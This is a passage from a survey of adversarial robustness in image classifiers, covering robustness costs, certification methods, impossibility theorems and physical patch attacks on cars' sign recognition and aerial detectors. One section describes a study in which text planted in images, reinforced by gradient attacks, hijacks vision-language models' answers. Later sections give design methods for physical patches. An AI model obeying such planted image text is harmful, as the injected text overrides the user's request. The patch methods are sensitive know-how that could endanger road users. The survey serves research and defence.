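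*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the test that researchers widely consider the most reliable. For an adversarially trained network, an AutoAttack score is a reasonable estimate of robust accuracy, though probably slightly too high. For a new kind of defence, AutoAttack is only a first test, and researchers should also try an adaptive attack.

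### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on hardened models rarely give the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 hardened models from the leaderboard with that of ordinary models. The last column compares each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Pictures and attacker's limit | Hardened models | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, clean | Average loss against a similar design |
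|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps in 255 per value | 98 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps in 255 per value | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps in 255 per value | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% accuracy on unaltered pictures, about 13 points below the best ordinary model. That gap may overstate the effect of robustness training, because the best ordinary model could have a different design and far more training data. Comparing models of similar design is a better measure. On ImageNet, it shows that the training adds eight or nine errors in every 100 unaltered pictures, and these errors occur whether or not anyone attacks the system.

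The two sources for these scores differ on which CIFAR-10 model is most robust. Bunzel gives the model in the first row 75.28% robust accuracy, but *RobustBench*'s own list gave it 73.10% in May 2026. That list ranked a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The lower figure for the first-row model is safer to use, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. Neither source includes a CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024.

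### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss can be inherent in the task, so better training would not remove it. A numerical version of their example shows why. Suppose each input contains one strong value, +1 or −1, that matches the true label 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 weak values, random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

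A single weak value is almost useless, but a classifier that adds up all 10,000 weak values is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can make the weak values of one class look exactly like those of the other, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

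No classifier can have the best of both. If the strong value is right with probability $p$ (at least one half) and the classifier's clean error rate is $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the inputs themselves. The weak values correspond to the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Tsipras and colleagues also found that hardened networks tend to use only features that correlate strongly with the correct label.

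The example proves that such a conflict can exist, but photographs may not behave like it. Critics reply that much of the measured gap comes from too little data and from networks that are too small. *RobustBench*'s list supports them for CIFAR-10, where three entries use the same network design:

| Training data for the same design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training set (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
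| With extra pictures (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With better synthetic pictures (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose together. The two models from 2020 come from the same paper, so the extra pictures are the most likely cause of the first improvement. In Bunzel's ImageNet figures, the average hardened model of 2019 scored about 25 points below the best ordinary model of that time, and the average hardened model of 2024 scored less than 14 points below. Better data and methods have narrowed the gap. But none of the 186 hardened models matched the best ordinary one, and the large losses on CIFAR-100 suggest that the gap is harder to close when a classifier must distinguish many similar classes.

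### What more data and computation could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this progress could go. They hardened networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. With synthetic pictures of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

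where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains however large they become.

The researchers used the formulas to allocate computation more efficiently. One of their networks used the same training computation as the previous record holder and had less than a third of its weights, yet its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. Their largest network set the record of 73.71%. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed, or about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 high-end processors. Extrapolating that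 far is very uncertain, but scaling up today's method would be impractical even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

Of the 10,000 test pictures, 2,629 still fooled the researchers' best network. To check whether people could recognise what these showed, three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled each one. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people confidently made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

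An adversarial example is supposed to keep its true class, and these pictures arguably don't, which would make them invalid. If the human raters had labelled all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The standard test therefore overstates how far the network is from human performance, but the network is still about 17 points behind. Three raters from the researchers' own team are too few to establish the exact share of invalid pictures, and the study covers only small pictures and one family of networks.

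### Computation at the time of use

Another idea is to use more computation when the system answers. Some AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a longer chain takes more computation. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning drove the success rate of several text attacks towards zero in tests by Zaremba and colleagues (2025). It helped much less with images. Attacks using a set of images altered to fool other models succeeded against an OpenAI reasoning model 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of computation shown.

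McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked picture. They tested three related models that answer questions about images, with no adversarial training, a moderate amount and a great deal, respectively. Each picture contained text meant to hijack the model's answer, and a gradient attack altered the pixels to reinforce the text. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success.

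After 300 steps, the attacker's loss on the most heavily hardened model was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The instruction made almost no difference on the moderately hardened model (7.2 with it and 7.0 without it), and the attack succeeded despite it on the unhardened model. Each figure averages only two runs, but a test on a larger reasoning model gave a similar result. Longer reasoning added little robustness until the researchers had hardened the part that processes images.

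Hardening also changed what a successful attack looked like. Noise-like changes were enough to make the unhardened model call a football a cube, but to fool the most hardened model, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube. Computation at the time of use can therefore add to adversarial training, but on this evidence it can't replace that training for images.

### Changes outside the training limit

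Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that reads handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy held up to that limit and fell sharply for slightly larger changes. The network also resisted fairly large changes when the limit applied to their total length instead of to each pixel. But Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on changes capped per value gives limited protection against attacks that use a different measure.

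Bad weather can fall outside the limit too. In a *RobustBench* demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy, while three hardened ones had 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. *RobustBench* adds that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, so fog is an unfavourable case. The result still shows that a buyer can't assume a network with high robust accuracy will withstand other kinds of image damage.

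An attacker can look for the attack that works best against a particular model. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Each model was less accurate than random guessing under the attack that worked best against it.

Training a classifier on several kinds of change protects it against a wider range of attacks, but the developer has to think of each kind in advance and run the extra attacks during training. Developers have also hardened malware detectors and retrained Go programs against known attacks, though the attacker's options in both cases are much harder to list than small shifts in colour.

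## What can and cannot be proved about resistance

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated size can alter the label a model gives to a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower limit on the model's robust accuracy, whereas attack tests give only an upper limit.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple arithmetic. In the earlier example, reversing a score of 2 took a shift of more than 0.02 in every value, so no smaller shift can change the label. Neural networks are much harder to analyse. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that checking a common type of network exactly is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of all known methods for such problems grows exponentially with the problem's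 size. Practical methods are therefore conservative, and sometimes fail to certify an input whose label no permitted change could alter.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input and lets the network vote on them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change such a vote can withstand. Their procedure has four steps:

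1. The developer trains a network, the base classifier, on noisy pictures. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. When a picture arrives, the system makes 100 noisy copies and takes the base classifier's most common label as its candidate.
3. It makes 100,000 more noisy copies and counts how many receive the candidate label. From this count it calculates $p$, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy receives that label.
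4. If $p$ is above one half, the system returns the label with a certified radius $R$. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation. The formula is exact for two classes. It is also safe for more, because the other classes together can't have a probability above $1 - p$.

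To see why it works, suppose an attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all base classifiers that gave the right label to a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. That boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original picture. After the move, the share of copies still on the correct side is

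$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the length of the change, is less than $R$. Every other base classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well. Because a flat boundary is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

Take $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, with colour values between 0 and 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, $R$ is about 1.16. Shifting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves the picture by

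$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

The certificate therefore doesn't cover the attack that most CIFAR-10 tests use, although it covers a shift of 5 steps in 255 per value. The attack may still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. To reach 1.74 with the same noise, the base classifier would need a $p$ of about 0.9997. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.75 would also be enough if $p$ stayed at 0.99, but stronger noise hides more of the picture, which tends to lower $p$.

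Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave models little protection. Smoothing differs because it takes a vote across noisy copies of the input while the system is in use. This creates a new classifier, whose decision changes only if the label changes on a large share of those copies.

The vote takes a lot of computation. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture. Labelling a picture without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds, using 100 copies, but the system then abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can also make the system abstain by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied. This never produces a wrong label, but it makes the system less usable.

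The proof can also fail if unlucky noise samples make $p$ too high, a chance that Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. A different measure, probabilistic robustness, is the share of random changes that leave the label correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 models on this measure and presents it as a complement to worst-case robustness. Probabilistic robustness gives weaker assurance against an attacker, who needs only one of the rare changes that make the label wrong.

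### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer. If each input value $x_i$ may change by up to $\varepsilon$, it starts with the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ for each value and calculates the lowest and highest possible results at each layer. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

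The simplest version, interval arithmetic, ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two parts of a network copy the same input value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors grow until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. More careful methods split the problem into cases, which takes much longer.

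Developers therefore train networks to have narrow ranges. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared a network hardened by adversarial training with a second network trained both to imitate it and to have narrow ranges. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps in 255, the hardened network was 41.99% accurate under AutoAttack, but the researchers' verification program could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds. The second network was 36.69% accurate under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy was 53.69%, almost 20 points below the hardened network's.

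Lipschitz networks take another route to a proof. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most by which a network can magnify any change to its input. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the label. The calculation needs only one run of the network, but the developer has to know $L$. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a safe value that is usually far too high. Ten layers that can each double a change would give $L$ = 1,024, even if the whole network never magnifies a change that much. Designers avoid this by building every layer so that it can't lengthen a change at all, which keeps $L$ at 1.

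### Certified accuracy in recent work

The table gives results from 2026 papers. AD-CERT is the network Melis and colleagues trained with bound propagation, and SortNet is an older Lipschitz network they include for comparison. LipNeXt is a Lipschitz design from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). HyCAS uses smoothing and comes from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

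| Network and method | Pictures | Attacker's limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, bound propagation | CIFAR-10 | 2 steps in 255 per value | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| AD-CERT, bound propagation | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps in 255 per value | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps in 255 per value | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | total length 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
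| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | total length 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| HyCAS, smoothing | CIFAR-10 | total length 0.75 | up to 85.4% | 44.3% |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | ImageNet | total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| HyCAS, smoothing | ImageNet | total length 1.5 | up to 72.3% | 32.7% |

At a limit of 8 steps in 255, the best certified accuracy here is 40.39%, whereas adversarially trained networks reach about 74% in attack tests. Certification at that limit also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures far more. SortNet mislabels 45% of them, which would make it useless for most purposes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that Lipschitz methods outperform bound propagation on this test.

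The high figure for LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 holds for a change of total length 0.14, about a twelfth of the 1.74 calculated above. On ImageNet, HyCAS certifies more pictures than LipNeXt, and against larger changes. But its guarantee is probabilistic, and Hu and colleagues observe that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 pictures or fewer. On chest X-rays, HyCAS's certified accuracy fell from 61.9% for changes of length 0.5 to 41.4% for changes of length 1.0.

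Some smoothing systems use an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before the vote. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these systems certify more ImageNet pictures than its own method, but they take 9 to 12 times as long. Even the faster methods would be slow for a car that must react to a road sign within a fraction of a second.

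### What a certificate leaves out

Many harmless-looking changes are larger than the certified radius. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 moves it by 5.5, almost five times the radius of 1.16 in the worked example. Turning a single black pixel white moves it by 1.73. A person would recognise the object just as easily after either change, but the proof covers neither. Malware authors can change thousands of bytes without affecting what a program does, so certified malware detectors need a different kind of limit.

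A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the proof guarantees only that it stays wrong for all nearby inputs. The same applies to an object outside the model's classes. A CIFAR-10 network, which has no class for bicycles, may label a bicycle "horse" and receive a certificate for that answer.

An operator sees only the picture that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the change was smaller than the certified radius calculated for the altered picture, the original would have received the same label. A larger change may produce a picture whose wrong label also has a large certified radius. In 2020 Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein constructed such pictures using smooth, natural-looking changes in colour and shading. A system that accepts every certified label would accept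 the wrong labels on these pictures.

The proof holds only for the exact network that the developer analysed. It no longer applies if an intruder alters the weights, and an intruder who replaces the output can attach any certificate to any label. Resistance to corrupted training data requires a separate guarantee, which *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) aims to provide.

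### Impossibility from high-dimensional geometry

Several theorems limit what any classifier could achieve. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in a high-dimensional shape to lie close to the boundary of any region that fills half the shape.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied two classes of points, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre. The spheres had 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they all lie in one round cap. Even then, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is only about

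$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.10. With one error in a million it is still only 0.21, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. A classifier that makes any errors worth measuring therefore has errors close to almost every point.

But the theorem allows a perfect classifier. One that measures each point's distance from the centre and divides the classes at 1.15 makes no errors and resists every change shorter than 0.15.

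Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that also covers classifiers without errors. Let all possible pictures form a cube, with each value between 0 and 1. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of this cube, the share of pictures that it already mislabels, or that a change of length $\varepsilon$ could make it mislabel, is at least

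$$1 - V\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

$V$ measures how tightly the pictures of that class cluster. It is their highest density divided by the density they would have if they filled the cube evenly. If $V = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.74$, at most 7 in a million of these pictures are safe, whichever classifier is used.

### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Photographs don't come close to filling the cube. The bound at $\varepsilon = 1.74$ becomes empty once $V$ passes about 146,000, which takes very little clustering in 3,072 dimensions. A class that avoided just 0.4% of the range of each value and filled the rest evenly would have a $V$ of about 220,000. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and by Salvatore and colleagues' measure, the pictures of one class vary in only about 10 independent directions. Their $V$ is therefore far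 higher, and the theorem sets no useful limit.

The proof about two overlapping balls by Sutton and colleagues depends on a similar assumption. They allow some clustering, but for the distances used earlier (a margin of 0.1 and an attack of length 0.2), the density may exceed an even spread by a factor of only about 1.005 per dimension. Their balls also overlap, so the two classes are close together. Photographs of different classes are further apart. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes and found that in every pair at least one value differed by about 54 or more steps out of 255. An attacker limited to changing each value by at most 8 steps can't make up that difference, so a rule that labels all these pictures correctly under attack must exist.

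Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) estimated concentration directly from standard image datasets and found that it could not account for all of the weakness of trained networks. This supports the view that the weakness comes more from the networks than from the images.

The proof that robustness is impossible doesn't apply to low-dimensional data, but a classifier trained on such data can still be fooled. An adversarial picture can be unlike any photograph a camera would produce, and ordinary training gives a network no examples of how to label such pictures. A developer still has to train the network to handle them correctly.

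Human vision is evidence that robust classification is possible, at least for small changes. People normally give a photograph and its adversarial version the same label, so brains must already classify images fairly robustly. But when Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, changes designed to fool networks also made people's answers less accurate.

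### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

A robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks of this kind in 2018, and Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan extended the work in 2019. In a simplified version, each input contains its own label twice. One copy is a faint mark in a single value, which an attacker can easily reverse. The other is encrypted and spread over thousands of values with an error-correcting code, so small changes can't destroy it.

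An ordinary learning program finds the faint mark and classifies every unaltered example correctly. Anyone with the key can read the encrypted copy, and so classify correctly under attack. A program with only labelled examples would have to break the encryption to do the same. More examples don't help, because the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The result assumes that the encryption is secure, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Other researchers have used related assumptions to construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

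There is little reason to think that recognising photographs is a task where a robust classifier exists but can't feasibly be learned, because natural images aren't encrypted. Degwekar and colleagues also proved that any task with this gap could be used to build cryptographic tools, which would be surprising for photographs. Human vision is further evidence against the idea, since brains do extract robust information from pictures, although evolution and years of experience prepared them for it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take an enormous amount of computation, but their estimate applies only to today's method, and nobody has proved that a better one must need as much.

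## Printed patches, altered signs and false sensor signals

The attacks and proofs described so far concern changes to stored colour values. Someone who wants to fool a passing car's camera usually can't change those values, but can put a sticker on a sign, lay a printed sheet on a vehicle's roof or shine a laser at a sensor. The change can be visible, but it has to work after printing, from many distances and in changing light. A printed pattern designed to do this is called an adversarial patch. Some patches have fooled production cars, but patches fail much more often on real cars than in digital tests.

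### From the design to the camera

A pattern loses colour and detail before it reaches the model. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured these losses for printed decals meant to hide vehicles from an overhead camera. They first printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested, so an attacker who ignores the printer's limits designs a pattern that it can't reproduce.

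The camera then removes detail. In the researchers' standard setting, each pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so a decal 2 m wide spanned about 36 pixels. Its design was 256 dots wide, so about seven dots in each direction merged into one pixel, and any detail finer than a pixel was lost before the picture reached the model.

Distance and viewing angle had the largest effects. In simulated city scenes, the researchers tested a decal against a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. They had designed the decal using that model's weights. They counted a success when the model located a vehicle without the decal but not with it. The decal succeeded 69.1% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 m and 3.6% of the time from 50 to 63 m. Its success rate was 28.9% when the camera looked almost straight down and zero when the camera was tilted by more than 60 degrees. Time of day mattered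 less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

Printers' limited range of ink colours does not reliably protect models from printed decals. Against three of six segmentation models, a decal restricted to colours the printer could produce was more effective than one designed with a wider range. Tests of eleven more decals ruled out the two explanations Shrestha and colleagues had suspected, that fewer colours or duller colours helped the design process.

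The pattern also has to work on pictures that the attacker hasn't seen. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated pictures, and each worked on its own picture. A single pattern meant for all vehicles and views worked on 58.3% of the same pictures, and on 41.7% when it also had to be printable. Examples of a patch hiding a whole vehicle may therefore show patterns fitted to one picture, which a real attacker could seldom use.

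### Designing for many views at once

An ordinary gradient attack searches for a change that fools the model on one stored picture. Anish Athalye and others devised a method called expectation over transformation to make printed objects that fool the model from many positions. It averages over the conditions in which a camera might photograph the object.

The attacker first chooses a collection $T$ of possible transformations, such as changes of angle, size and brightness. The design problem, as Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, state it, is then

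$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x'),\, \tilde{y})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] < \varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the original sign, $x'$ is the altered one and $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. Each $t$ turns a design into one possible view of it. The loss $L$ is low when the model outputs $\tilde{y}$, and $d$ measures how different the two signs look. To hide an object, an attacker replaces the loss with the detector's confidence.

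An attacker cannot average over every possible view, so they test the design on a small random batch of views, adjust it slightly and repeat. Morgulis and colleagues sampled new transformations at every step, so the design had to work under far more conditions than if they had reused a fixed set.

To see which patterns do well on average, suppose a camera sees a sign from ten viewpoints, and a pattern has to lower the detector's score by 2 to hide the sign.

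| Pattern | Reduction in score | Average | Viewpoints at which the sign is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at one viewpoint, 0 at the others | 1.0 | 1 of 10 |
| B | 3 at every viewpoint | 3.0 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 4 at nine viewpoints, 0 at the last | 3.6 | 9 of 10 |

The method rightly ranks B above A. But it ranks C above both, although C leaves the sign visible from one viewpoint. B would be the better choice against a car that needs only one clear view of the sign.

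### Road signs and production cars

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car supplier Harman, tested whether altered speed-limit signs could fool a car already on sale. They designed the alterations to fool their own classifiers, trained on photographs of German signs, and relied on the same alterations also fooling the car. They used only shades of grey, which made the changes look more like wear or sun damage. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on the car, but they report that their signs consistently fooled its recognition system in drive-by tests. This is good evidence that alterations designed on other classifiers can fool a production car, but it gives little indication of how common the weakness is.

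In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide signs from four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each against two research models, which made six versions. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack and car function. The researchers tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour. They put the signs up only for the test, so the cars could not have known about them from a map.

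Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate (89.8%) and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it fooled none of these four cars.

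Three runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. By the usual 95% standard, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The pattern across all 30 combinations is stronger evidence, and it shows that success against one car does not reliably predict success against another. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four.

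### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for between 20 and 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds.

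Memory makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car takes 20 pictures as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign in each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack has to succeed 20 times in a row:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12 .$$

An attack that hides a sign in 90% of pictures then works on only about 12% of approaches, because it has to work in all 20 pictures. Taking more pictures makes a false sign more likely to succeed, because the car has to accept it only once. A fake that fools the model in 10% of pictures has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of being stored in memory.

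A manufacturer could require several detections before the car remembers a sign. This would protect the car against false signs but make real signs easier to hide.

| Detections required out of 20 pictures | Hiding attack that works on 90% of pictures | False sign that works on 10% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds 12% of the time | succeeds 88% of the time |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
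| 5 | 96% | 4% |

No setting works well against both attacks, so the choice depends on which error is worse. A car that misses a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, while one that responds to a false stop sign can brake without reason in front of other traffic.

The assumption that pictures are independent exaggerates the effect. Successive pictures look alike, so an attack tends to succeed or fail on several in a row. If all 20 rose and fell together, hiding would succeed 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If $f_j$ is the attack's success rate in stretch $j$ and there are $m$ stretches, then

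$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{false sign accepted}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

The number of stretches is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the car can recognise the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. A car at 25 miles per hour covers the last 30 m in 2.7 seconds. That gives about three stretches if memorising takes a second, and 54 if it takes a twentieth of a second. The car-park tests were run at 5 miles per hour, which gave a memorising car five times as long to notice the sign as it would have at 25. The tests may therefore understate how well hiding works in normal traffic.

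The researchers applied these formulas to outdoor measurements of research models, averaging over common speeds and memorising times. In the last two columns, each attack transfers to six models that the attacker had not used.

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average per picture, with the weights | Whole approach, with the weights | Average per picture, by transfer | Whole approach, by transfer |
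|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When the attacker had the model's weights, RP2 hid the sign in every picture taken from 25 to 30 m away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 m. That failure at close range ruins the attack, but an average over all distances would conceal it. False signs built with SIB did much better, with calculated success rates of 87.6% when the attacker had the weights and 64.2% when the attack was transferred from another model. Wang and colleagues didn't try false signs on the four cars, so these high rates still need to be tested on the road.

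Memory doesn't fully explain the road results either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled does have it. Differences between the cars' AI models, which the manufacturers keep secret, must also matter, so Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential factor. Their result doesn't contradict that of Morgulis and colleagues, who changed how a car read a sign instead of hiding the sign. The effect of a changed reading depends on whether a later reading replaces it in memory, which neither study tested.

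### Vehicles seen from the air

A vehicle looks small in images from a drone or tall building, and the attacker can put a patch on its roof or on the ground beside it. Woo and Lee (2026) compared these placements in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They attacked YOLOv3, an older detector that draws a box around each object and gives a confidence score, and used its weights to design the patches.

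The researchers first pasted the patches into aerial pictures. Strips on the ground around three sides of the car lowered the detector's confidence by 85.51% on average, compared with 72.59% for a patch on the roof and 67.43% for strips on two sides only. They then printed the patches at full size and filmed three cars from about 40 m up in a side street and 60 m up in a car park. In the street, the roof patch worked better than the strips. It cut average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips around the car cut it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground depend on exact alignment with the car, while a roof patch moves with it and stays in view.

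The reversal depends partly on the measure. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false detections and is 100% for a perfect detector. It was 56.22% without patches, 7.46% with the strips and 5.98% with the roof patch, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly more effective on screen. Their finding that simulating fog, rain and snow during design makes patches weaker also depends on the measure, because those patches lowered confidence less but generally lowered mean average precision more. Lower confidence hides a vehicle only if the score falls below the system's threshold for reporting one.

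### Control patches of the same size

Any large object on a vehicle's roof covers part of the vehicle and changes its appearance, so a detector may miss the vehicle whatever the object looks like. To find out how much the object's design contributes, a researcher has to repeat the test with an ordinary pattern of the same size in the same place.

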